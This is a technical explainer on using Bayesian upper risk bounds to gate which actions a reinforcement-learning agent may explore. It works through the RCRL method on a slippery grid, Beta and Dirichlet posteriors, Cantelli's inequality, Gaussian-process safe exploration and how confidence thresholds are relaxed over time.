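# Bayesian confidence intervals on estimated risk as a gate on an AI agent's exploration

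## Risk, exploration and Bayesian intervals

A risk gate is a rule that limits which actions a learning machine, usually called an agent, may try. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how dangerous each action might be, and the gate permits an action only if a cautious upper value from that distribution is below a set ceiling. The distribution is Bayesian, meaning that its probabilities express how far the available information supports a claim. Researchers have studied such gates mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

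Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. It is often the only way an agent can find out what an untried action does. Most of the theory assumes that later successes can make up for a bad trial. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, trace this view to standard assumptions that losses are bounded, that the environment resets after each attempt, or that the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. None of these holds for a self-driving car in a fatal crash, since no amount of careful driving afterwards makes up for it.

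Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that exploration without those assumptions can end in an agent's destruction or incapacitation. Their result concerns agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently give up on any course of action, because in some possible environment one more try would bring maximal reward forever. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. The agent therefore ends up destroyed, unless it first loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no path to near-maximal reward forever. It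 also relies on an extreme standard of optimality, and an agent that settles for less can avoid this outcome. Cohen and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent may at some point judge further exploration not worth the risk.

Caution alone does not solve the problem. As Liaw and Plaut explain, if one untried action is boundlessly good, another is boundlessly bad, and nothing shows which is which, an agent can only guess, so every method of safe exploration needs some outside knowledge. A Bayesian gate includes this knowledge as a starting belief about the risks. The field has not settled on one source of such knowledge, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of learning agents in the real world.

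### A robot on a slippery grid

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tests a gate of this kind, called Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL), on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal region through a narrow passage with unsafe squares close by. At each step it chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay where it is. The chosen action happens with probability 96%, and each of the other four happens with probability 1%.

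This example illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot's square is its state, and the five options are its actions. A transition probability, written P(s′ | s, a), is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Here it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an unsafe square ends the attempt. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high total reward over the long run. This setup is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, nobody tells the agent afterwards which action would have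 been best, so it has to find out by comparing results.

The risk of an action is the probability that it leads to a specified harmful outcome within a stated number of steps. For the robot, the harmful outcome is entering an unsafe square. The number of steps can change how the risks of two actions compare. If the robot is directly beside a single unsafe square, with no others nearby, moving away and staying put are equally risky over one step, because in both cases the robot enters the unsafe square only through a 1% slip. Over two steps, if the robot makes its second move as safely as it can, moving away first carries a risk of about 1.0%, while staying first carries nearly 2.0%, because the robot is usually still beside the unsafe square when it has to move again. Mitta and colleagues define risk this way, with the agent choosing the actions it expects to be safest after the first.

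The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance: even after crossing the floor a million times, the robot will still slip on 4% of its moves. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The robot doesn't know at first that the figure is 4%, but more data can reduce this uncertainty. Since risk is a probability, epistemic uncertainty about risk is uncertainty about the value of a probability. A gate has to handle the two kinds separately, because an action with a well-known risk of 1% may be acceptable, while an action whose risk is probably 1% but might be 30% may not be.

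### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before it sees any data. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each candidate value by how likely that value made the observation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The updated distribution is the posterior. If the prior treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and an action has caused harm w times in n independent trials, the posterior density of the risk p is proportional to p^w (1 − p)^(n − w). The posterior mean is (w + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula that Kaelbling and colleagues give for the chance that a gambling machine pays out.

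If an agent has tried one action 10 times, with 1 harm, and another 1,000 times, with 166 harms, the posterior mean risk is exactly one in six for both (2/12 and 167/1,002). But the middle 90% of the posterior runs from 3.3% to 36.4% for the first action and only from 14.8% to 18.6% for the second.

The difference does not matter for a single further trial, as judged by the agent's own belief, because the chance of harm is the posterior mean, which is one in six for both actions. There are three other reasons to look beyond the mean. First, the little-tried action's mean depends heavily on the prior. If the designer had started from a prior worth eighteen additional harmless trials, perhaps because of good results in a simulator, that mean would drop from 16.7% to 6.7%, and the other action's only to 16.4%. Second, an action that passes once may then be used many times. A thousand uses of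 the well-tried action would cause close to 167 harms, whereas a thousand uses of the other might plausibly cause 30 or 360. Third, a safety requirement often concerns the true risk, not its average over the agent's uncertainty. If the risk must stay under 20%, the posterior probability of a breach is about 32% for the little-tried action and well under 1% for the other. Mitta and colleagues likewise object that an agent that considers only expected risk may prefer an action with a lower estimate and much less evidence behind it.

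### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

The ranges just given are credible intervals. A 90% credible interval contains the unknown value with 90% probability, given the prior and the data. Such intervals are often called "Bayesian confidence intervals", although a confidence interval is a different, frequentist concept.

A confidence interval belongs to frequentist statistics, which ties probability to long-run frequencies. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) give the standard definition of an X% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have, in repeated sampling, an X% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The percentage describes the procedure, not any single interval it produces. Neyman founded the theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937),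 where he distinguished random variables from unknown constants. He did not know the thousandth decimal of π, but it was fixed, so the probability that it lay in a given range could only be 0 or 1. An unknown risk is a constant in the same sense.

Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show how much the two readings can differ. It takes two independent observations from a continuous population whose mean is unknown. If the first is larger, it reports the whole number line, and otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of all intervals from this procedure contain the true mean, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who sees a particular interval can tell with certainty whether it contains the mean. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, nonetheless found the misreading in every population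 that researchers had examined, including people with long experience and a substantial education.

A gate decides on one action at a time, after the data are in, so it needs the probability that this action's risk is too high. Only a posterior gives that probability, which is why the gate uses credible intervals. However, credible intervals depend on the prior. Confidence intervals contain the true value at the stated rate over repeated use, whatever that value is, provided their statistical assumptions hold. Credible intervals have no such guarantee for each possible true value, and if the prior is badly wrong, they can miss the true risk far more often than the stated percentage suggests.

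### Why the upper end matters, and which way it counts

The gate uses only the upper end of the interval, because an action that turns out less dangerous than expected does not compromise safety. This end is an upper risk bound, the value that the risk stays below with a stated posterior probability. A central 90% interval leaves 5% of the posterior above it, so its upper end is a 95% upper risk bound. This bound is 36.4% for the little-tried action and 18.6% for the well-tried one.

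The lower bound indicates whether further investigation could be worthwhile, but it is never a reason to go ahead. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for robots among unfamiliar terrain and objects, a state counts as safe with high probability when the upper bound on its danger is no higher than the threshold, and as unsafe with high probability when the lower bound is at or above it. If the threshold falls between the two bounds, more information might still show the state to be safe. Refusing everything in between therefore means refusing some safe actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) acknowledges in its analysis that even a safe policy's actions can look unsafe while the agent still knows little.

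This rule is the opposite of the one found in older literature on exploration. In 1993 Leslie Kaelbling published the interval estimation algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe in their survey. It records successes and trials for each action, computes a confidence interval for each probability of success, and picks the action with the highest upper bound. A smaller error rate α widens the intervals and leads to more exploration. This principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, remains standard. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the upper confidence bound algorithm, which applies the same idea to expected reward.

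If the counts above had been successes instead of harms, interval estimation would choose the little-tried action, because its upper bound of 36.4% is higher than the other action's 18.6%. With harms, a gate with a ceiling of 20% refuses the little-tried action and permits the other. Both rules use the upper bound, but a wide interval favors an action when the quantity is good and counts against it when the quantity is bad. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) works with losses, so its optimistic algorithm uses the lower bound, although it keeps the name "upper confidence bound". Optimism about risk would likewise mean using the lower bound.

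Optimism makes sense where mistakes do little harm. In the survey's gambling example, a bad choice wastes only a pull of the lever, and the pull supplies data that correct the error. But when the gate blocks an action, the agent collects no direct evidence about that action, and the interval may stay wide indefinitely unless evidence arrives by another route. In Liaw and Plaut's model, too, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened had it acted, yet they argue for pessimism wherever errors are irreparable.

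### The gate and its settings

The gate permits an action if, given the data so far, the posterior probability that its risk lies at or below the risk ceiling is at least the required confidence. In symbols, the condition is

Pr(risk ≤ ceiling | data) ≥ C.

This amounts to checking that the upper risk bound at confidence C does not exceed the ceiling. The designer sets the belief (the prior and the model that updates it), the required confidence C, and the ceiling, which Mitta and colleagues write as Φmax.

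The prior, the required confidence and the ceiling can each change the verdict on the same data. With a uniform prior, a required confidence of 95% and a ceiling of 20%, the action with 1 harm in 10 trials fails because its bound is 36.4%. It passes if the designer lowers the required confidence to 60%, because the posterior probability that the risk is below the ceiling is 68%. It also passes if the designer instead raises the ceiling to 40%, or keeps the original confidence and ceiling but includes the eighteen extra harmless trials in the prior, which lowers the bound to 15.3%. For the action with a thousand trials, the same change of prior lowers the bound only from 18.6% to 18.3%.

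## Computing an upper bound on an action's risk

Risk is simplest to bound when an action either causes harm at once or does not, with the same unknown probability p of harm on every trial. Statisticians usually describe belief about p with a Beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. α is the number of harmful trials plus a starting value from the prior, and β is the number of harmless trials plus its own starting value. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, explains that the Beta is convenient because the posterior after any number of trials is also a Beta. The review suggests the uniform prior, α = β = 1, for someone who knows nothing about the probability.

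### How many harmless trials it takes

From a uniform prior, n harmless trials lead to the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The posterior probability that the risk exceeds some value x is the area under this curve to the right of x, which is (1 − x)^(n + 1). For the 95% upper bound this area is 5%, so

(1 − x)^(n + 1) = 0.05, and therefore x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

Before any trial the bound is 95%. After 10 harmless trials it is 23.8%, after 100 it is 2.9%, and it first drops below 1% after 298. For small risks the bound after n harmless trials is close to 3/(n + 1), so a ceiling ten times lower needs about ten times as many trials, and the bound first drops below 0.1% after 2,994.

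Engineers have long used a frequentist version of this calculation. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the general method as well established, and for tests without a time dimension it assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. The tester calculates the smallest number of runs that a system with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing without a failure. The answer is 299, one more than in the Bayesian calculation, because the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra harmless trial.

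A single harm among the trials raises the number of trials the Bayesian calculation requires from 298 to 472, and other priors can raise it much further. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares Beta priors with a conservative approach. In that approach, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain interval, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. With a small number of failures, the conservative approach needs roughly ten times as many trials as the Beta prior. For some sets of stated beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure can restore the required confidence.

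The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines assessors who start from Beta priors but allow for some chance that the tests are positively correlated. On a conservative analysis, their confidence in the bound grows more slowly than the standard formula implies, reaches a maximum, and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests continue to accumulate. This happens because strongly correlated tests would often produce a very long run without failures, even from a system with a high failure rate. For example, an agent that tries an action a hundred times on one dry morning has not tested it on wet floors.

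### Beliefs about where an action leads

In RCRL, Mitta and colleagues model where each action leads and derive the risk from that, because a single probability of harm per action cannot describe the dangers on the slippery grid. A robot there that tries to move right may land in any of five squares, and the danger may lie two moves away.

Each pair of a state and an action has its own Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. It has one positive number, called a count here, for every possible next state. When the agent takes the action and lands in state j, it adds 1 to the count α_j and leaves the other counts alone. If α_0 is the sum of all the counts for that pair, then

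- the mean probability of landing in j is α_j / α_0;
- the variance of that probability is α_j(α_0 − α_j) / (α_0²(α_0 + 1));
- the covariance between the probabilities of landing in two different states j and k is −α_j α_k / (α_0²(α_0 + 1)).

The means depend only on the proportions of the counts, while the variances shrink as the total count grows. The covariance is negative because the probabilities must sum to one, so if one next state is more likely than the agent estimated, the others combined must be less likely.

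Two features of this model affect the bound. First, Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can see whether each state within a fixed number of steps (two for the grid robot) is unsafe, so it does not have to learn this. The risk calculation looks no further ahead than that, so the uncertainty in the bound concerns only movement. They note that a designer could replace the yes-or-no label with a probability if the robot's sensors were unreliable. Second, the agent holds a separate belief for each action in each square, which makes 2,000 Dirichlet distributions for 400 squares and five actions. A slip in one square changes only the belief about that square, even though the floor is equally slippery everywhere.

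### Working backwards over several steps

The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can after its first action. This avoids circularity, because the agent's actual later choices would depend on the risk estimates it is computing. Mitta and colleagues judge safety here by the agent's mean transition probabilities. They compare the assumed behavior to that of someone learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who tries something slightly risky and then lands.

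The calculation works backward from the final step, where a state has risk 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. With one more step to go, the estimated risk of an action is the sum, over all next states, of the mean probability of reaching that state multiplied by its risk. A safe state's risk is the lowest among its actions, and an unsafe state's risk stays at 1. After m rounds, the agent has an estimated m-step risk for each action in its present state.

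In the earlier example of a robot directly beside a single unsafe square, suppose that the square is to its left and that the counts for each action are 12 for the intended result and 1 for each of the other four. If the robot stays put and then moves right, it can enter the unsafe square on the first move, or remain where it is and slip on the second. Any other first move takes it out of reach. Its two-step risk is

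x_u + x_s · y_u,

where x_u is the probability that "stay" takes the robot into the unsafe square, x_s is the probability that "stay" leaves it in place, and y_u is the probability that "right" takes it into the unsafe square. With mean values this is 1/16 + (12/16)(1/16), or 10.9%. If the robot tries to move right both times, the estimate is 1/16 + (1/16)(1/16), or 6.6%.

These figures apply to a robot that takes the safest action after its first move. RCRL does not require this, because the gate may again permit a riskier action on the next turn. The robot's actual risk over those two steps can therefore be higher than the m-step risk.

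### Approximating the mean and variance

The agent doesn't know the three probabilities in that expression, and for more than one step its belief about the risk generally has no standard form. Mitta and colleagues approximate its mean and variance with the delta method, which replaces a curved function by its tangent at one point. Write g for the risk as a function of all the transition probabilities, p for their unknown values and p̄ for their means. The first-order Taylor expansion is

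g(p) ≈ g(p̄) + Σ (∂g/∂p_i)(p_i − p̄_i),

with the derivatives evaluated at the means. The differences p_i − p̄_i average out to zero, so the approximate mean is g(p̄), the figure from the backward calculation. The approximate variance is

V̄ = Σ Σ (∂g/∂p_i)(∂g/∂p_k) Cov(p_i, p_k).

Beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent, so only covariances within a single pair remain in the sum.

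When the robot stays and then moves right, the derivatives with respect to x_u, x_s and y_u are 1, 1/16 and 12/16. The formula gives a standard deviation of 7.13 percentage points. The exact value is 7.16, slightly higher because the tangent leaves out the combined effect of errors in x_s and y_u. For a one-step risk, the function is a straight line, so the mean and variance are exact.

The mean can be slightly off too. If the robot tries to move right twice, the same unknown probabilities apply to both moves, and since they are negatively correlated, the true mean is 6.62%, not 6.64%. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) state that this error vanishes if beliefs about different states are independent and the agent never visits a state twice in one episode. They point out that any problem with a fixed number of steps meets the second condition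 if the step number becomes part of the state. But the copies of a square at different steps would share the same unknown slipperiness, so the robot's problem would fail the first condition. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an earlier second-order method by Mannor and colleagues that estimates this bias as well as the variance, under the same kind of Dirichlet beliefs.

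### Cantelli's inequality

A mean and a variance do not determine a quantile. A distribution with mean 10% and standard deviation 5 points could have its 95% point in many different places. RCRL covers all of these possibilities with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. For a quantity Z with mean 0 and variance 1, and any v ≥ 0,

Pr(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1/(1 + v²).

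Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a one-line proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Whenever Z is at least v, the ratio (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability that Z is at least v therefore cannot exceed the average of the square, which is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², or 1/(1 + v²).

To obtain a bound with confidence C, set 1/(1 + v²) equal to 1 − C. This gives v = √(C/(1 − C)), the number of standard deviations to add to the mean, and the upper risk bound is

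Φ = mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C)).

The multiplier is 3 at C = 0.9, 4.36 at 0.95 and 9.95 at 0.99. For the robot beside the unsafe square, the upper bounds on two-step risk at C = 0.9 are 32% for staying and then moving right, and 25% for moving right twice.

Mitta and colleagues tested three priors on the grid, giving the intended result a count of 1, 12 or 96 and each other result a count of 1. The table shows what each prior implies, before any data, about the one-step risk of an action not aimed at the unsafe square. It compares Cantelli's bound at C = 0.9 with the exact 90% point of the belief. The exact point can be computed here because the probability of one outcome under a Dirichlet distribution follows a Beta distribution.

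| Counts | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Cantelli bound Φ | Exact 90% bound | Posterior probability below Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 99.1% |
| 12, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 98.3% |
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 98.2% |

This one-step risk depends only on the count for the unsafe square and the total count. Compared with the first prior, the second therefore adds the equivalent of 11 harmless trials, and the third adds 95. Under the first prior, every action has the same bound of 0.69, including a move straight into the unsafe square. Under the second, that move has a mean risk of 0.75 and a bound of 1.07. The bound can exceed 1 because Cantelli's inequality does not take into account that a probability cannot. This is harmless, since a bound above 1 is over any sensible risk ceiling.

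The last column shows the effect of using a bound that holds for every possible distribution. A designer who asks for 90% confidence gets more than 98%, and the agent needs extra data to pass. Ion and colleagues show that Cantelli's inequality is exact only for a distribution with two possible values, one far above the mean and one slightly below it. An agent that was nearly sure the floor was dry, but allowed for a small chance of solid ice, might have a belief of roughly that shape. The Beta beliefs in the table have very different shapes.

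*Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) calls Cantelli's inequality "excessively conservative" for many applications and recommends the tightest inequality whose assumptions hold. If the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the bound on the tail probability to 4/(9(1 + v²)) when v is greater than √(5/3). *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses this inequality to keep vehicles from colliding when the disturbances are not normal. A designer could also treat the belief as normal. The choice has a large effect on the earlier example of an action with a uniform prior and no harms.

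| Method | What it assumes about the belief | Standard deviations added at 95% | Harmless trials for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Bell-shaped | 1.64 | 262 |
| Exact Beta quantile | Exactly a Beta | depends on the counts | 298 |
| Vysochanskij–Petunin | One peak | 2.81 | 379 |
| Cantelli | Finite mean and variance | 4.36 | 534 |

The normal approximation requires the fewest trials because it underestimates the upper bound. After 262 harmless trials, the exact 95% bound is still 1.13%. Beliefs about small risks have a long tail towards higher values, which a symmetric bell curve cuts off. The single-peak inequality is safe in this example because the belief always peaks at zero, and it needs 155 fewer trials than Cantelli's inequality. To use it for a risk over several steps, the designer would first have to show that the belief has only one peak.

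### What the convergence theorem covers

Mitta and colleagues support their approximations with a theorem about the long run. As data accumulate, the ratio

(approximate mean − true risk) / √V̄

converges in distribution to a standard normal. The estimate settles on the true risk, and V̄ correctly measures the size of the remaining error. The theorem requires the agent to visit every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, which is the usual assumption behind proofs that Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward, finds the best policy.

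A gate works against that assumption by stopping the agent from taking some actions. An action that never passes the gate may get no visits, or only those that the fallback happens to supply. The theorem therefore fits least well for actions the agent has hardly tried, which are the actions for which the bound matters most.

The proof also excludes true risks of exactly 0 or 1. Mitta and colleagues call these cases irrelevant because the agent then has no risk to manage. But the agent doesn't know in advance which actions are harmless, and the normal limit fails for them. For example, if an action can never lead into the unsafe square and the agent starts with counts of 1 for each of five outcomes, the mean and standard deviation of the believed risk become nearly equal after many trials. The ratio therefore settles at 1 instead of following a normal distribution. Even with more data, the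 exact 95% bound stays at about 3.0 times the mean risk, while the normal approximation gives about 2.6 times.

The stated confidence C is only approximate whenever the risk covers more than one step. Cantelli's inequality holds for a belief's exact mean and variance, and the appendix of the RCRL paper derives Φ from those, but the algorithm uses delta-method approximations instead. The conference version by Mitta and colleagues accordingly describes Φ as a level the agent can trust "according to its approximations". If V̄ is too small, as in the two-step example, Φ comes out too low. Cantelli's inequality is loose enough to easily absorb an error of that size (0.03 percentage points in the standard deviation), but the theorem doesn't bound the error after a finite number of visits, and both the horizon and the uncertainty can be much larger than in the example.

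### Exact quantiles, sampling and variance recursions

The agent can bound a one-step risk with a quantile of a Beta distribution, without Cantelli's inequality. If several next states are unsafe, it can add up their counts, because the total probability of landing in any of them also follows a Beta distribution. Standard software computes the quantiles almost instantly. The bound depends on the prior and assumes independent trials, but it involves no further approximation.

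For risk over several steps, posterior sampling can replace both the delta method and Cantelli's inequality. The agent draws a set of transition probabilities from its Dirichlet distributions, runs the backward calculation with them, and records the resulting risk. It repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as the upper bound. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) explains that solving the equations for long-run value with transition probabilities and rewards drawn from the posterior yields a draw from the posterior over values. An m-step risk is a value of this kind, with a reward of 1 for first entering an unsafe state.

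Sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the belief, but it requires a full backward calculation for every draw, each time the agent needs fresh bounds. The bound also varies with the random draws. With 1,000 draws, a nominal 95% bound will usually have a posterior confidence between 93.6% and 96.4%, and at a required confidence of 99.9%, the bound would depend on the one or two largest draws. In the minimisation step, the later actions must stay fixed at those the agent currently considers safest. If the program picks the safest actions anew within each draw, it computes the risk of an agent that already knows the true probabilities, and the bound comes out too low.

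Another option is to keep Cantelli's inequality but calculate the variance more accurately. Luis and colleagues prove that, under their two conditions, the posterior variance of a long-run value obeys an exact backward recursion much like the one for the value itself, whereas earlier recursions gave only an upper bound. In one of their small examples, the older method gives a variance of 21.3, while the true variance is 15.7. They wanted a more accurate variance because they add the uncertainty to estimated rewards to encourage exploration, and an inflated variance sends the agent to places where it has little to learn. A gate is safer with a variance that is too large than with one that is too small, though it then needs extra trials, so the older upper bound may suit a cautious designer better than the delta method.

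Designers can also bound the transition probabilities first and then the risk. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds a region around the mean transition probabilities of every state-action pair and plans for the worst case within the regions. It divides the permitted error equally among the pairs so that all the regions hold at once with the desired confidence. On the robot's grid, a total error of 5% leaves 0.0025% for each of the 2,000 pairs, which makes every region wide. The robot can reach only a few pairs in two steps, and splitting the error among those alone would make their regions much narrower.

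### Continuous spaces

Counting fails when states or actions vary continuously, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same point. It has to infer the danger of an untried point from nearby ones. The common tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which a chosen formula, the kernel, fixes how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Given some noisy measurements, it yields a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) at every point x, including untried ones, and the bounds are

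μ(x) ± β σ(x).

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, apply such bounds to a safety margin, a function that must not fall below zero. Because a higher margin is safer, the cautious estimate is the lower bound, which amounts to an upper bound on danger. In one experiment, the margin reflects the steepness of the ground under a simulated Mars rover. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and the experiment used a limit of 25°. Their method bounds a property of the terrain, whereas Φ bounds the probability of an accident.

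Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point the agent ever visits is safe, which is stronger than a guarantee for each action separately. The designer chooses δ, a small number. The theorem assumes that the agent starts from a set of safe points, that the noise has thin tails, and that the true safety function is smooth, with a known limit on how much it varies as measured by the kernel. The multiplier β grows with that limit, with the noise, and with the amount the agent could learn from its measurements. In their experiments, they replace β with 3 throughout because the theoretical value makes exploration less efficient. They report that 3 ensures safety in practice, but the theorem no longer applies. If the Gaussian process exactly described the agent's belief, 3 standard deviations would correspond to 99.87% confidence at any single point.

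The computation requires inverting a matrix with one row per measurement, and with standard methods the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The kernel is a more serious weakness. Its length-scale sets how quickly the function is assumed to vary. Suppose the margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any data, and the agent measures a margin of 1 at some point without noise. With the most common kernel and β = 3, the agent can treat other points as safe up to about 0.32 length-scales away. Doubling the length-scale doubles this distance, although the agent has learned nothing new, and a Gaussian process with too long a length-scale can lead the agent to treat ground as safe up to the edge of a cliff and beyond it. For the Mars maps, Turchetta and colleagues tune the length-scale with 1,000 noisy measurements per map, which on a real mission might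 come from satellite images. Mitta and colleagues criticise an earlier safe-exploration method for assuming that nearby states are about equally safe. Their separate Dirichlet beliefs avoid this assumption, but the agent must learn about each square from scratch.

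## How the gate decides and how its threshold moves

RCRL runs its gate in a loop that repeats at every step. The designer supplies the number of steps m over which to count risk, the ceiling Φmax, and the required confidence C(n), where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current state. Mitta and colleagues describe the loop as follows.

1. For each action, the agent calculates the approximate mean and variance of its m-step risk and combines them into the upper risk bound Φ, using the current value of C(n).
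2. It permits every action whose Φ is at or below Φmax.
3. If no action passes, it permits only the action with the lowest mean risk, or all the actions that tie for lowest.
4. It picks one of the permitted actions at random, favouring those with higher learned reward values.
5. It takes the action, observes the new state and the reward, and updates both its beliefs about movement and its reward values.

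On the slippery grid, the robot has at most 400 moves per attempt, and what it has learned carries over to the next attempt.

### One learner for reward, one for risk

Mitta and colleagues describe this as two agents in one. The pessimistic one holds the Dirichlet beliefs and computes Φ. The optimistic one uses Q-learning, which keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action as an estimate of the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the agent replaces Q(s, a) with

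(1 − μ) Q(s, a) + μ (r + γ × the highest Q-value in the new state),

where r is the reward just received, μ is the learning rate (0.85 on the grid) and γ is the discount factor (0.9). If all values start at 0, the first successful crossing raises the value of the final move to 0.85. The next time the robot makes the move before that one, its value rises to 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.65.

The agent chooses among permitted actions using the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favours high values. At T = 0.1, an agent choosing between actions with values of 0.85 and 0.65 takes the better one 88% of the time. Before the first success, all values are 0, so the agent is equally likely to choose each permitted action.

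The gate acts before the softmax, so a refused action can't be chosen, however high its reward value. If a penalty for harm is instead subtracted from the reward, as is common, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. On the grid, rewards alone give the reward learner little incentive to avoid unsafe squares, because entering one earns 0, the same as running out of moves.

Calling the reward learner "optimistic" is a little loose, because it doesn't add the kind of uncertainty bonus that interval estimation uses. *ActSafe*, a later method, is closer to the usual meaning. It plans optimistically about how the unknown environment behaves, which leads the agent to explore what it hasn't yet learned, but it stays pessimistic about the safety constraints.

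### When no action passes

The fallback in step 3 sets no upper limit on risk. If every action looks too dangerous, the agent still takes one, and it stays in what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" until it reaches a state where some action passes the gate. They argue that this allows continued progress and fits their definition of risk, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can after its first move. The fallback also supplies data about actions that the gate would otherwise refuse.

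The fallback ranks actions by mean risk and ignores how uncertain each mean is. Suppose the ceiling is 10% and the agent has two actions, one with 1 harm in 10 trials and the other with 170 harms in 1,000. With uniform priors, their mean risks are 16.7% and 17.1%, so the agent takes the first. At C = 0.9, the first action has an upper bound of 48% and the second has one of 21%. For a single move, the action with the lower mean is the better choice given the agent's beliefs. An agent that falls back repeatedly in the same state might do better with the action that has the lower upper bound.

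Other methods require a fallback already known to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues start from a set of safe points, and some earlier researchers let the agent hand over to a human expert when the risk is too high. Mitta and colleagues object that an expert is not always available. Their own fallback needs no expert, but it is only as safe as the least dangerous action in the current state, which may still be unsafe.

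### Three meanings of an adaptive threshold

An agent with a gate usually becomes bolder over time. Calling its threshold "adaptive" can refer to any of three changes. The interval may narrow because the agent has collected data, the required confidence may change, or the ceiling itself may change.

In the earlier example, an untried action has counts of 12, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and is not aimed at the unsafe square. Its one-step bound at C = 0.9 is 24%, so a gate with a 10% ceiling blocks it. The table shows how much each quantity must change, with the others held fixed, for the action to pass.

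| What changes | What it takes for the action to pass | New evidence about the action |
|---|---|---|
| The interval | 24 harmless trials | 24 trials |
| The required confidence | C falls from 0.9 to about 0.29 | None |
| The ceiling | Φmax rises from 10% to 24% | None |

Only the first change depends on what happened when the agent tried the action, and it can be reversed. If the 25th trial caused harm, the bound would rise from just under 10% to about 15%, and the gate would block the action again.

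The third kind of change is less common in this literature, but *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for a four-legged robot. The designers train policies at several levels of caution. An optimistic bandit algorithm then tries them and settles on the one that performs best in the robot's new surroundings, within two minutes on the real robot. The risk level there is a parameter of conditional value at risk, a measure that averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, rather than a ceiling on the probability of harm. A designer who selected Φmax in the same way would need a performance score that counted harm heavily enough, because otherwise the algorithm would tend to pick the least restrictive ceiling.

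### Why RCRL lowers the required confidence

RCRL combines the first two kinds of change. The ceiling stays fixed, the intervals narrow as data arrive, and C(n) falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state. Mitta and colleagues require only that C(0) is below 1 and that C(n) decreases to zero, and they give no formula for the schedule they used in their experiments.

As the schedule lowers C, the multiplier on the standard deviation, √(C/(1 − C)), falls from 3 at C = 0.9 to 1 at C = 0.5 and 1/3 at C = 0.1. In the limit C = 0, the multiplier is 0 and the gate compares only the mean risk with the ceiling.

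They lower the required confidence because the best policy may require actions the agent is still unsure about, and the agent might never try them if the requirement stayed high. They point out that a safeguard remains, since even in the limit the agent never takes an action whose estimated mean risk is above Φmax. The fallback is an exception because it applies exactly when no action passes.

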